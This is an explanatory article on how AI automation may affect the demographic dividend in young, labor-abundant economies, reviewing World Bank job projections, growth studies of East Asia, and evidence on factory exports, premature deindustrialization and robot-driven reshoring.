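# AI automation and the demographic dividend in young, labor-abundant economies

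## Young populations, jobs and the demographic dividend

The demographic dividend is the rise in income per head that can follow when falling birth rates increase the working-age share of a country's population. South Korea and, later, China are the usual examples. As birth rates fell, both countries moved many of their large generations of young adults from farms into export factories, and both became much richer. Governments in Africa and South Asia want to do something similar with the young people who will reach adulthood there over the next few decades. Those young people will look for work while AI systems take over a growing share of office tasks, including tasks that companies in rich countries now pay people in India or the Philippines to do. Economists disagree about whether this will prevent countries from earning a dividend the way South Korea and China did, and about what will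 happen to countries with many young people if it does.

### How falling birth rates change a population

In most countries that have grown rich, death rates fell first, especially among small children, while couples kept having about as many babies as before. The number of children grew, so each working adult had many people to support. Then birth rates fell. As the large generations of children grew up and looked for work, with smaller generations behind them, the working-age share (people aged 15 to 64 as a share of the whole population) rose for decades. The share falls again once the large generations retire, so a country has a limited time to benefit from it.

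A little arithmetic shows where the dividend comes from and how a country can miss it:

income per head = (output per worker) × (workers ÷ people of working age) × (people of working age ÷ population)

Suppose the working-age share of the population rises from 52 to 65 percent. If the employment rate among working-age people and output per worker stay the same, income per head rises by a quarter. But if that employment rate falls from 60 to 48 percent at the same time, the whole gain disappears. The gain also shrinks if the new adults find work but produce very little.

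Falling fertility is essential to the demographic dividend. The World Bank noted in *Development and the next generation*, its World Development Report for 2007, that young people who have fewer children than their parents did may boost growth by raising the share of the population that works. A youth bulge, meaning an unusually large share of young people (commonly those aged 15 to 24) in the adult population, is therefore not the same as a dividend. A country where women still have five children each can have a very large youth bulge, but its working-age share will barely change because an even larger generation of small children follows. Public discussion tends to conflate the youth bulge with the dividend. The World Bank's *FAQ* (2026) on jobs, for example, defines the dividend by the number of workers relative to children and the elderly, but then describes the arrival of more than a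 billion young people at working age as the window of opportunity.

### Who is young, and where

The fullest recent account is *The Global Jobs Challenge*, by the World Bank economists Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026). Using the United Nations' World Population Prospects 2024, it estimates that about 1.2 billion people will reach working age between 2025 and 2035 in emerging market and developing economies, roughly every country outside the rich world. They will be 15 to 24 years old in 2035. The regional figures below are in millions.

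| Region | Aged 15–64 in 2025 | Aged 15–24 in 2035 | Change in people aged 15–64, 2025–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 746 | 332 | +625 (+84%) |
| South Asia | 1,153 | 278 | +166 (+14%) |
| Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan | 514 | 170 | +226 (+44%) |
| East Asia and Pacific | 1,470 | 285 | −206 (−14%) |

Unlike common usage, the Bank's definition of South Asia leaves out Pakistan, which will have about 59 million people aged 15 to 24 in 2035. The South Asian row shows 278 million, of whom 238 million are in India. Adding Pakistan brings the total to about 337 million, slightly more than in Sub-Saharan Africa.

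The two regions are at different stages, however. South Asia's largest cohort came of age in the decade to 2021, and its working-age population is now growing slowly. In Sub-Saharan Africa, where birth rates remain high by world standards, the cohort coming of age in the next decade is the largest the region has seen, and the working-age population will keep growing into the second half of the century. No region has ever added 625 million working-age people in 25 years; the closest was East Asia and Pacific, which added 535 million between 1977 and 2002. Tanzania had 4 million people of working age in 1950 and should have 80 million in 2050.

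The figures for 2035 are about as reliable as social forecasts can be, because everyone included in them is already alive. The figures for 2050 depend on how many children are born over the next nine years or so, and on migration.

Sub-Saharan Africa also starts its peak youth decade with a lower income per head than any other region had at the same stage. Government debt in the median Sub-Saharan economy was 56 percent of GDP in 2024, compared with 19 percent in East Asia and Pacific in 1977, so governments have less room to borrow for roads, power and schools.

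### Where "1.2 billion young people, 400 million jobs" comes from

Almost every recent speech on this subject compares 1.2 billion young people with about 400 million jobs. In October 2024, the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said that countries were on track to create 420 million jobs for 1.2 billion young people, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Urges Action for Expected 800 Million Jobless Youth* (2024). The World Bank's *Jobs* (2025) repeated the 420 million as the number of jobs that economies would generate over the decade. Banga wrote of about 400 million in an article that The Star reprinted in March 2026. In October 2026, Alexander De Croo, the head of the UN Development Programme, told reporters that there would be jobs for 400 million young people and none for the other 800 million, as allAfrica (2026) reported. The stated period has also lengthened, from ten years to "10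 to 15" to fifteen.

The Bank made a similar claim a decade earlier. Its press release *Addressing the Youth Employment Crisis Needs Urgent Global Action* (2015) estimated that one billion young people were about to enter the job market and that only 40 percent of them would get jobs that already existed.

The current figures rest on an estimate of what the cohort will be doing in 2035. Chrimes and colleagues carry current trends forward and find that just over 400 million of the 1.2 billion would be in work, while about 300 million would be neither working nor in education or training. They call this an "illustrative extrapolation" and warn that it is highly sensitive to its assumptions. As the Center for Global Development's *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* points out, the remaining 500 million or so would still be studying, many of them having only just turned 15. *The Global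 Challenge*, a page from Solutions for Youth Employment (S4YE), gives the same three-way split for 2033. The 400 million figure seems likely to have begun as part of such a breakdown and become a forecast of job creation as officials repeated it.

Subtracting 400 million from 1.2 billion gives the gap of 800 million, but about 500 million of those 1.2 billion people are students. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why the Real Path Out of AI Uncertainty and Poverty Is Smart Job Creation*, Banga allowed that the economists might be wrong, though not "by 800 million". A better estimate of the number of young people who will be neither working nor studying in 2035 is 300 million, compared with roughly 240 million in these countries in 2025. However, most of the 500 million students will want work within a few years of 2035.

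The pair of numbers also leaves out several things, including the retirement of older workers. Based on the change in the whole working-age population, developing economies need about 447 million more jobs by 2035. Not everyone of working age wants or has a job, so Chrimes and colleagues also scale that change by each country's employment rate in 2010–19, which lowers the figure to 269 million. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the same three methods give 332, 234 and 168 million. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, acknowledged at a conference in June 2026 that the 1.2 billion came from one of three methods, the one the Bank uses most (transcript of the World Bank's *Daron Acemoglu on the Good-Jobs Imperative*, 2026). Africa and South Asia stand out under all three methods.

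The numbers also don't measure the quality of the work. International employment statistics generally count a subsistence farmer or a street seller as having a job. Much of this work is informal, meaning it has no registered employer, contract or social insurance. Gill (2026), in *Jobs for the next generation*, showed that people in extreme poverty work almost as much as everyone else, and that 70 percent of those who work are self-employed or work in a household business. He called the International Labour Organization's definition of a job "unhelpful". A country could employ all its young people in such work and still see no demographic dividend.

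Finally, the projection does not account for AI, since De Croo said it assumes the current state of technology. Another post from the Center for Global Development, which also uses the 800 million gap, makes the related point that the shortage existed before AI replaced anyone. The gap is therefore not evidence that AI destroys jobs in poor countries.

Chrimes and colleagues find that in almost all of Sub-Saharan Africa, and in half the countries of South Asia, the working-age population will grow faster each year between 2025 and 2035 than employment grew in an average year of the 2010s. This comparison relies on much weaker assumptions than the extrapolation, so it is a stronger reason to think that work will be scarce.

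### Selling abroad, and what AI could change

Most countries with young populations are labor-abundant economies: they have many workers relative to their capital (machines, buildings, roads), and wages are low as a result. Low wages are a hardship, but they also help a country compete in export markets. An export route is growth by moving workers into factories or offices that serve foreign customers. For example, a woman in Bangladesh might leave a family farm to sew shirts for European shops, or a graduate in Manila might answer calls from an American bank's customers. Call-center, back-office and similar work done under contract for other firms is called business process outsourcing. Moving such work to another country, usually for its lower wages, is called offshoring.

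Foreign customers matter for job growth because local ones are poor. A barber in Dhaka can sell only as many haircuts as the neighborhood can pay for, but a shirt factory there can keep hiring as long as it undercuts factories elsewhere.

Much of the service version consists of routine cognitive work, meaning office tasks that follow learnable patterns, such as typing figures from paper invoices into a spreadsheet. AI can automate or augment this work. Automation means AI does a task in place of a worker, as when a chatbot resets a customer's password without involving an agent. Augmentation means AI increases what a worker can do while the worker keeps the task, as when software suggests replies to a new agent who is talking to a customer. The same program can do either, depending on how an employer sets it up.

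Leapfrogging means reaching a later stage of development without going through a stage that countries that developed earlier did. A familiar example is the millions of African households that got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline.

### The argument and its rival

The pessimistic argument about AI and young countries is a chain of four claims:

1. A young population raises income per head only if the young find productive work.
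2. Where this has happened, much of the work has come from export routes.
3. AI closes those routes, because software does routine cognitive work for less than even low-paid workers cost, and because automated factories no longer need cheap hands.
4. Large numbers of young people without work make a country unstable.

Few people defend all four at once. The need for productive work is widely accepted, but growth does not supply it automatically. Chrimes and colleagues estimate that in developing economies, an extra percentage point of output growth goes with only about 0.2 points of extra employment growth, half the figure for rich countries. The Center for Global Development's critique emphasizes this weak link because the Bank's plan relies on growth to produce the jobs. The link may look weak partly because of how employment is measured. Where most people work informally, a worker who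 loses a wage job often turns to farming or petty trade and still counts as employed, so total employment changes little in good years or bad.

Export routes have mattered most in East Asia, but countries have also added jobs in other ways. The five episodes of sustained employment growth that the Bank's economists studied include one in Australia, which was already rich, and one in Colombia, where natural resources played a large part. The factory route may have narrowed before generative AI existed, since manufacturing's share of jobs now tends to peak at lower incomes than it once did. The economist Dani Rodrik calls this premature deindustrialization.

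The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, the best-known advocates of the claim about AI itself, have argued that labor-saving AI could undo the gains poor countries made by joining the world economy. Chrimes and colleagues are more cautious. They expect export-led growth to be harder than before, but mainly because of slow trade growth and new trade barriers, and they treat AI's net effect on employment as still unknown. The Bank's leaders are much less guarded about instability. Banga has said that the dividend could become a "demographic time bomb", and Gill warns in the foreword to the jobs report that social unrest will flare if young people cannot find what their families need close to home.

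The rival claim is that AI opens another route, and the World Bank is also its most prominent backer. Its economists are hopeful about what they call "small AI", cheap tools that run on an ordinary phone and give a farmer or a pupil advice that would otherwise require an expert. A country might then raise incomes in farming, health care and education without first spending decades making clothes for export or staffing foreign call centers. This fits the Bank's wider strategy, which favors infrastructure, farming, health, tourism and manufacturing, partly because it believes they provide local work and stand to gain from digital technology.

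Both claims could be true. Manila might lose its call centers to AI while AI also raises maize yields in Kenya. The two camps disagree about whether gains at home would be large enough to replace lost export earnings, and whether they would create jobs. A farmer who loses less of her crop to disease is better off, but she may not need to hire anyone. So the rival claim is more convincing about incomes than about jobs, which are the main concern behind the fear of unrest.

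Others think both camps overestimate AI's effects. Gill's conference slides placed Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, among those who doubt that AI will have a big economic impact. If he is right, young Africans and South Asians will face much the same shortage of good work as they would have without AI.

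## Growth studies: when did a young population raise incomes?

The breakdown of income per head into output per worker, the employed share of working-age people and the working-age share is an identity: it holds by definition, in every country and every year. In growth form, it becomes a sum:

growth of income per head ≈ growth of output per worker + growth of the employed share + growth of the working-age share

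Suppose a country's working-age share rises from 55 to 65 percent over 30 years. If output per worker and the employed share of working-age people don't change, income per head ends up 18 percent higher, a gain of about 0.56 percent a year. But if the employed share also falls from 60 to 51 percent, that subtracts about 0.54 percent a year, and income per head ends up almost unchanged.

Even the full direct gain from a rising working-age share is modest compared with East Asia's growth between 1965 and 1990. Income per head grew by about 6 percent a year, so most of that growth had to come from output per worker. Economists mainly disagree about whether a rising working-age share helps raise output per worker or whether the two merely tend to occur together.

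AI will hardly change the working-age share over the next decade or two, because that share depends mostly on births that have already happened. It could lower the employed share if employers automate beginners' tasks faster than other work appears. In poor countries, though, much of the loss would come as lower output per worker, because people who miss out on office jobs usually end up in informal work and still count as employed. Augmentation would raise output per worker. In the 30-year example, it would need to add about 0.54 percent a year to offset the falling employed share.

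### East Asia between 1965 and 1990

Until the 1990s, economists mostly looked for a link between total population growth and income growth, and more than a dozen studies found none. Bloom and Williamson (1998), in *Demographic Transitions and Economic Miracles in Emerging Asia*, suspected that those studies had measured the wrong thing, because a newborn and a 20-year-old immigrant add equally to the population but only the immigrant can work.

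One study compared 78 economies over 1965–90, using separate terms for growth in the working-age population and growth in the whole population. It controlled for each country's starting income, schooling, life expectancy, openness to trade, institutions, government saving and geography. An extra percentage point of growth in the working-age population was associated with 1.46 points more growth in income per head, and an extra point of growth in the whole population with 1.03 points less. If population growth affected income per head only by changing the share of people of working age, the two numbers would be 1 and −1.

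The table shows what Bloom and Williamson's estimates imply for each region, in percentage points a year. The ranges cover four versions of their equation.

| Region | Growth of income per head, 1965–90 | Working-age minus total population growth, 1965–90 | Estimated contribution of demography, 1965–90 | Forecast contribution, 1990–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 6.11 | 0.81 | 1.37 to 1.87 | −0.44 to −0.14 |
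| Southeast Asia | 3.80 | 0.54 | 0.91 to 1.81 | 0.62 to 1.10 |
| South Asia | 1.71 | 0.24 | 0.41 to 1.34 | 0.77 to 1.38 |
| Africa | 0.97 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 1.10 | 0.68 to 1.63 |

For East Asia, the identity alone would give 0.81 points. The estimates are about twice that, so if they are right, age structure also raised output per worker. Bloom and Williamson think saving explains part of the difference, because parents with fewer children can save more, and their savings pay for machines and factories.

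The highest estimates are less trustworthy. Africa's working-age population grew no faster than its total population, so the region had no demographic dividend, yet in the highest estimate demography accounts for more than all of its economic growth. That estimate comes from a version of the equation in which population growth of any kind appears to raise income. The lowest estimates seem a better guide. They come from versions that require the effects of working-age and total population growth to cancel out when the two rates are equal. In these versions, demography accounts for a little over a fifth of East Asia's growth and about a quarter of South Asia's much slower growth. The regional figures are simple averages across countries, so India has the same weight as the Maldives.

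Later accounts have tended to give larger estimates. A 2026 overview, *Population changes and demographic dividends*, gives a potential boost of 2 to 3 percentage points a year and cites the East Asian "Tigers" as an example. Bloom and Williamson's highest estimate for any single economy was 2.3, for Singapore.

### Which way the causation runs

Couples tend to have fewer children as they get richer, so a higher working-age share can be a result of growth as well as a cause. Economists try to separate the two with an instrument, a variable that affects growth only by changing the working-age share. Bloom and Williamson tried several, including past population growth, population policy and religion. The instruments were too weak, and Bloom and Williamson wrote that they could not dismiss reverse causation.

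Bloom, Canning and Malaney (1999), in *Demographic Change and Economic Growth in Asia*, found strong evidence that higher incomes lowered fertility in the region, but judged that a significant part of the demographic change had causes other than income growth. The most likely are imported medicine and pest control. Sri Lanka had no economic boom before its death rate fell from 21.5 to 12.6 per thousand between 1945 and 1950, when the government sprayed the island with DDT to control malaria.

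The strongest test so far is Kotschy and Bloom's *Population Aging and Economic Growth* (2023), which follows 145 countries in five-year steps from 1950 to 2015. They use a better instrument, predicting each change in the working-age share from the share of the population aged 15 to 19 five years earlier. Growth over those five years cannot have caused these people's births. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in the working-age share raises income per head by 0.8 to 1.0 percent, which is about what the identity implies. A higher share then adds another 0.1 to 0.4 percent in the following period.

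This effect is smaller than Bloom and Williamson's, partly because Kotschy and Bloom hold physical capital and schooling constant. Their main estimate therefore excludes any increase in output per worker from the extra saving or longer schooling that smaller families may bring.

The economists Ronald Lee and Andrew Mason have studied the saving channel most closely. They call it the second dividend, the first being the gain from having more workers per consumer. People who expect a long retirement and have few children to support them need to build up assets. If they invest those assets productively, capital and output per worker rise. Because this happens as a population ages, it can continue after the working-age share starts to fall. Mason, Lee and colleagues projected in 2017 that the first dividend would fade in Asia and the Americas over the next 10 to 15 years, and would turn into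 a loss of at least a third of a percentage point a year in Europe, which the second dividend would offset. For young countries the second dividend is far off, and it depends on the first, because people in poorly paid informal work can save very little.

### How much of the dividend is education?

South Korea's birth rate fell while its schools expanded enormously, so their effects on income are hard to separate. Educated women have fewer children, so a country that sends its girls to school gets both a higher working-age share and better-educated workers about a generation later. Crespo Cuaresma, Lutz and Sanderson (2014), in *Is the Demographic Dividend an Education Dividend?*, argued that earlier studies had credited age structure with gains that came from schooling.

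Their working paper, *Age Structure, Education and Economic Growth* (2012), reports tests for 105 countries over 1980–2005. It distinguishes a translation effect, the arithmetic gain in income per head from having more workers per head, from a productivity effect, in which a change in age structure also raises output per worker. When the equation included only the change in average years of schooling, the estimates for age structure and employment were larger than the arithmetic alone would imply. When it also included the level of schooling, statistical tests could no longer distinguish the estimates from the arithmetic effect. Schooling also had larger effects. In low-income countries, a typical change in schooling gains corresponded to 1.31 percentage points of annual growth, compared with 0.42 for a typical change in the growth of the labor force relative to population.

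These tests are less decisive than they sound. With schooling fully included, the coefficient on the working-age share was still close to 1.0, while arithmetic alone predicted about 0.1. The margin of error was wide enough to include the arithmetic value. The tests found no evidence of a productivity effect, but they could have missed a fairly large one.

Lutz, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2019), in *Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend*, used data on more than 165 countries for 1980–2015 to estimate how the effect of the working-age share on growth varied with schooling. Their coefficients imply that a higher working-age share went with slower growth where less than about 31 percent of people had completed lower secondary school, and with faster growth above that level.

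Lutz and colleagues also simulated alternative histories. They estimate that if South Korea's schooling had stayed at its 1970 level, its income per head in 2015 would have been about a third of its actual level, whereas freezing its age structure would have barely lowered it. The second result is hard to reconcile with the identity. South Korea's working-age share rose from roughly 54 percent in 1970 to 73 percent in 2015. With output per worker and the share of working-age people employed unchanged, freezing the working-age share would have cut income per head by about a quarter. The simulation probably omits this effect, because it used a version of the model that kept only statistically significant terms, and labor force growth, which accounts for much of the effect, was not significant in the full model.

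In their simulation for Nigeria, age structure plays a larger role. If Nigeria had expanded schooling as South Korea did, its income per head in 2015 would have been 29 percent higher. If it had also had South Korea's age structure, the total gain would have been about 65 percent.

Kotschy, Suarez Urtaza and Sunde (2020), in *The demographic dividend is more than an education dividend*, replied with data on 159 countries for 1950–2015. They measured the working-age population instead of the labor force, because people join or leave the labor force in response to the economy. With schooling held constant, a 1 percent rise in the working-age share was associated with 0.69 percent more income per head, in both poor and rich countries. Schooling and a high working-age share also reinforced each other. Within the working-age population, people aged 40 to 54 contributed most to growth, so a country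 with a large generation of 20-year-olds may wait two decades or more for the full benefit.

The education critics seem to have gone too far in dismissing age structure, as the reply argues. But both sides find that a high working-age share does little for later growth where most adults have only primary schooling. This matters for Africa and South Asia, which Gill described in June 2026 as unprepared on education.

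### Institutions and policy

Bloom and Williamson wrote that East Asia benefited because it had suitable institutions and policies, but their tests showed no evidence that better institutions or more open trade made the demographic effect larger.

Bloom, Canning and colleagues (2007), in *Realizing the Demographic Dividend*, did find such a link, using data from 85 countries over 1960–2000 and an index of institutional quality that includes corruption, the rule of law and the risk that the state will seize property. Their coefficients imply that a 1 percent rise in the working-age share goes with about 1.6 percent more income per head at the average institutional quality outside Sub-Saharan Africa, and about 0.7 percent more at the average within it. These figures are rough because the underlying estimates are imprecise.

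They also concluded that growth in Africa follows the same pattern as elsewhere. When they tested the coefficients one at a time, only the one for starting income differed significantly between African and other countries. However, their joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the coefficients were the same, and their sample had only 19 African countries. A more basic problem is that sub-Saharan Africa's working-age share hardly changed over the period, averaging 52 percent against 60 percent elsewhere. The region had almost no dividend to measure, so forecasts of an African dividend rely on evidence from other continents.

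If institutions matter as much as Bloom and colleagues found, the youngest countries start at a disadvantage. Chrimes and colleagues cite the World Bank's 2025 scores for the public services that firms rely on, in which low-income countries average 34 out of 100 and high-income countries 67.

### Jobs and output in three regions

According to Gill, employment has grown much more slowly than output, with the widest gaps in East Asia and South Asia. A wide gap can be good, because output growth minus employment growth is growth in output per worker, and no country gets rich without it. The gap becomes a problem when employment also grows more slowly than the working-age population, because the employed share of that population then falls and reduces the dividend.

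South Korea avoided this between 1986 and 1997, during one of the five episodes of sustained employment growth that Chrimes and colleagues examined. The others were in Australia, Chile, Colombia and Singapore. Across the five, employment grew by 3.4 percent a year, about double its usual pace, and output growth was about 50 percent higher than in other years. None of the episodes was in Africa or South Asia. The economists chose them because employment had grown, so the study cannot show whether other countries tried the same policies and failed.

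Over the next 25 years, the working-age population should grow by about 0.5 percent a year in South Asia and 2.5 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa, the two youngest regions. If output grew by 4 percent a year in both and the employed share of the working-age population held steady, output per worker would grow by about 3.5 percent a year in South Asia but only 1.5 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa would have to create jobs five times as fast as South Asia just to keep that share steady, and would have much less growth left to raise pay.

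Faster growth would help, but if each extra point of output growth adds 0.2 points to employment growth, it takes five extra points to raise employment growth by one. That is more than the total growth developing economies can now sustain, which Chrimes and colleagues put at just over 4 percent a year in the 2020s, down from 6 percent in the 2000s.

### Africa's slow fertility decline

The working-age share started to rise around 1970 in East Asia, in the mid-1980s in South Asia and only in the late 1990s in Sub-Saharan Africa. It is now close to its peak in India but still far from it in most of Africa, because birth rates there are falling slowly.

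Slow fertility decline delays the dividend and reduces the yearly gain. If a country's working-age share rises from 52 to 65 percent in 30 years, that adds about 0.74 percent a year to income per head. If the same rise takes 60 years, it adds about 0.37 percent a year. The total is the same, but a smaller yearly gain is easier to lose. A fall in the employed share from 60 to just under 54 percent over 30 years would cancel it. While fertility stays high, each new school intake is also larger than the last, so governments must keep adding classrooms and teachers just to maintain the schooling on which the gain seems to depend.

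All of this is true regardless of what AI does. It also makes AI's effect on output per worker relatively more important in Africa, because a change of 0.4 percent a year in either direction would be as large as the gain from age structure.

The long-run outlook is better. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, in *Africa's Prospects for Enjoying a Demographic Dividend*, cite United Nations projections in which Africa has more working-age people per dependent by mid-century than Asia, Europe or Northern America, partly because those regions will have many more retired people by then. Within Africa, Bloom and colleagues expected in 2007 that Ghana, Ivory Coast, Malawi, Mozambique and Namibia would gain most over the following 20 years. They were less sure about Nigeria and Tanzania, where they expected the working-age share to rise strongly but thought the institutions were too weak to count on a dividend.

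## The record of factory and service exports before generative AI

Much of East Asia's growth between 1965 and 1990 came from moving farm workers into export factories. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, opportunities for this kind of growth had shrunk almost everywhere outside Asia. Exports of office services, a newer alternative, were growing fast but employed few of the people who needed work.

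### What export factories gave unskilled workers

An export factory can employ people with little schooling because the foreign client supplies much of what a poor country lacks. In Mexico's maquiladoras, or export assembly plants, workers put together parts sent by US firms, and the finished products go back across the border. Each worker has to learn only a few steps. Mexico set up the system in 1965 by exempting the plants from tariffs on imported parts. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, reports that the maquiladoras' share of Mexican manufacturing jobs rose from 4 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 2002.

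Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2015) gives two reasons why factories raised incomes so quickly. A worker who moves from a farm to a factory usually produces much more immediately. Registered factories in poor countries also tend to catch up with the productivity of factories in rich ones, whatever their country's other weaknesses. This catch-up would make factories especially valuable in Sub-Saharan Africa, where weak institutions seem to have reduced the gain from a rising working-age share.

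Exports created jobs, at least for a while. Winkler, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *Linking Trade to Jobs, Incomes, and Activities*, studied 45 industries in 48 countries, mostly rich or middle-income, from 1995 to 2018. When an industry's exports rose by 10 percent, its employment rose by 3.1 percent, or 5.3 percent in manufacturing. Suppliers also hired more people. But the overall link came from the years before 2007. For 2007–18, the estimates were either too imprecise to distinguish from zero or failed a test of the method. Winkler and her co-authors suggest that exporters may have switched to machines that replace workers.

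Job counts don't measure whether factory jobs improve workers' lives. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested this in Ethiopia with a randomized trial, published in 2018. Five firms had more qualified applicants than entry-level jobs, so Blattman and Dercon randomly assigned nearly 1,000 applicants, mostly young women, to three groups. One group got a job offer, another got about $300 and business training, and the third got neither.

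A year later, the people offered factory jobs earned little more than those who had received nothing, because they worked longer hours for lower hourly pay than informal work offered. Most had quit factory work within months. Each month of factory work raised the rate of serious health problems by about one percentage point. The cash and training raised earnings by about a third. When Blattman, Dercon and Simon Franklin followed up after five years, they found almost no difference between the groups, and the harm to health had faded too.

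The trial is good evidence against the idea that any factory job lifts a young person out of poverty. But the case for the factory route depends on hundreds of factories competing for workers and pushing up everyone's pay, which the trial can't measure because five firms are too few to change wages in a town.

### Why factory jobs now peak earlier

As countries grow richer, manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises and then falls. To measure premature deindustrialization, Rodrik used data on 42 rich and poor countries from around 1950 to 2012. His equation was roughly this:

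manufacturing's share of jobs = country effect + decade effect + a × ln(income per head) + b × ln(income per head)² + similar terms for population

Because a is positive and b is negative, the share first rises with income and then falls, peaking where ln(income per head) = −a/(2b). The country effects account for lasting differences between countries, such as geography. The decade effects show whether countries had fewer factory jobs in later decades than countries with the same income and population had earlier.

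Over the whole period Rodrik studied, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at close to 20 percent, when income per head reached about $5,500 in 1990 dollars. After 2000, the average country's share was 8.8 percentage points lower than it would have been in the 1960s at the same income and population. When Rodrik allowed the relationship between income and this share to change in 1990, he found that countries have since reached their peak at about a third of the earlier income. Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked at around $14,000 a head, while India and many African countries seem to have peaked at around $700. The decline was largest for low-skilled workers. In 40 mostly European countries, manufacturing's share of low-skilled jobs fell by 4 points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of highly skilled jobs rose slightly.

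In the published version of *Premature deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2016) adds that the decline is premature in a second sense, because losing its most dynamic industries before it is rich may slow a country's growth.

For rich countries, Rodrik mainly blames technology. Factories became more productive and their goods became cheaper, but people didn't buy enough extra goods to keep all the factory workers employed. Poor countries are different because most are too small to affect world prices, so a country whose factories improve can sell the extra output abroad. In Rodrik's model of a small trading country, the change in manufacturing's share of jobs is proportional to:

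(productivity growth in manufacturing − productivity growth elsewhere) + change in the relative world price of manufactured goods

Suppose machines in rich countries and new factories in China push the relative price of manufactured goods down by 3 percent a year. A small country's factories must then raise their productivity 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of its economy to keep their share of jobs. A country can therefore lose factory jobs because of technology it has never used. The same could happen to a country that exports office work if AI lowers the world price of that work.

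Asia was the only region where manufacturing's share of jobs held up after Rodrik allowed for income and population, and manufacturing's share of output there did better than expected. Latin America did worst, losing even more factory jobs than the rich countries. Sub-Saharan Africa also lost heavily once he left out Mauritius, a successful exporter. Countries that mainly exported manufactured goods lost fewer jobs than the others. This suggests that manufacturing for export still worked for countries already good at it, and that their success made it harder for others to follow.

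More recent data look more encouraging. In *A manufacturing renaissance?*, Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) cover 51 economies from 1990 to 2018, 18 of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. They confirm that deindustrialization was widespread until the early 2000s, but find that it then reversed. Between 2010 and 2018, manufacturing's share of jobs rose from 11.9 to 13.4 percent in developing Asia and by 1.2 points, to 8.4 percent, in Sub-Saharan Africa. By their estimate, Sub-Saharan Africa has recovered more than half of the ground it lost between 1960 and 2010, after allowing for income and population. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, lists Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique and Senegal as the African countries behind the rise, and Cambodia, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Vietnam as the leaders in Asia.

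The rise in African manufacturing jobs doesn't look like a revival of the export route. Most of the new jobs seem to be in small, unregistered firms that make cheap goods for local customers. Some of these firms use modern methods and may grow, but they lack foreign demand. The rise also depends on the sample, and it disappeared when Kruse and colleagues used only the countries that Rodrik had studied. The underlying data are shaky, too. For Ethiopia, labor force surveys put the growth of manufacturing jobs at 2.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2013, while surveys of small industry for almost the same years put it at 14.6 percent.

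About a decade ago, some economists expected low-wage factories to leave China for Africa, as they had once left Japan for South Korea and Taiwan. Hirsch (2026), in *Demographic change, technology change and migration*, now thinks this move is unlikely, because rising automation and protectionism both encourage firms to produce closer to their customers.

### Robots and reshoring

Reshoring means bringing offshored work back to the client's country, whether people or machines do it there. In the 2010s, Adidas opened two "Speedfactories", one in Germany and one in the United States, where robots and about 160 workers made 500,000 pairs of shoes a year. A typical supplier's factory in Asia employs more than 1,000 people. In 2019, Adidas announced that it would close both plants and use some of their technology at its Asian suppliers.

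Faber studied Mexico between 1990 and 2015. He compared local labor markets according to what their export factories made in 1990, before US firms installed most of their robots. A town that made goods for a US industry that later bought many robots was more exposed than a town that served an industry with few. For each place he calculated:

exposure = sum over industries of (local export jobs in the industry ÷ all local jobs) × (new US robots in the industry × initial US reliance on Mexican imports ÷ all Mexican export jobs in the industry)

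Problems in Mexico might have led US firms to buy robots, rather than the reverse, so Faber predicted US robot purchases from purchases in other countries. He estimates that in a place with average exposure, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the period than it would have without US robots. Nationally, that means about 270,000 fewer jobs, or some 11,000 a year. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories also fell by similar proportions, which is consistent with US firms moving production home or no longer sending it abroad.

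The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, Faber (2019), *Robots and reshoring*, put the loss at 3.5 points and about 2 million jobs. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, which also studies Mexico and covers 2004 to 2014, estimates that one extra US robot per thousand workers cut the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. It found no change in total wage employment, because job losses in places where robots could do many of the existing tasks were offset by gains elsewhere.

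The effect of foreign robots is easier to isolate in Colombia, which had only 124 industrial robots of its own in 2016. Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, used social security records for 2011 to 2016 to estimate that each new US robot eliminated roughly one formal job in Colombia, between 63,000 and 100,000 jobs in total. They found the largest losses among women, older workers and employees of small firms.

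An updated study, *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), changes much of that picture. It followed 2.9 million workers in Colombia from 2009 to 2016. Workers in industries heavily exposed to US robots earned 1.4 percent less than those in lightly exposed ones, but spent no fewer years in formal work. The earnings losses were largest among high earners and employees of large firms. Exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector, which covers farming and mining. That is hard to reconcile with factories moving back to the United States, so the Colombian evidence now supports a small loss of pay better than a large loss of jobs through reshoring.

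Robots are also a tiny part of firms' technology spending. Hidalgo and Micco (2024), in *Computerization, Offshoring and Trade*, cite an estimate that firms in Europe and the United States spent about €11 per worker a year on robots between 1993 and 2016, compared with €1,722 on software and data. They therefore studied computers and software, which are closer to generative AI than robots are. Their data cover imports by six rich countries from more than 150 developing ones, in 88 sectors, from 1995 to 2018.

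Hidalgo and Micco compared sectors that rely heavily on routine tasks with sectors that don't, and checked whether imports fell further behind in the routine ones where rich countries had invested more in computers. Imports in a sector one standard deviation above average on both measures ended up 14 to 40 percent lower, relative to the average sector, and grew 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly. In sectors whose work is easy to move abroad, computer investment was associated with higher imports until 2001 and lower imports from 2002. Hidalgo and Micco interpret this as computers first making it cheaper to send work abroad, and later making it cheaper to do without sending it abroad. Because their method compares sectors with each other, it can't show whether poor countries' total exports fell.

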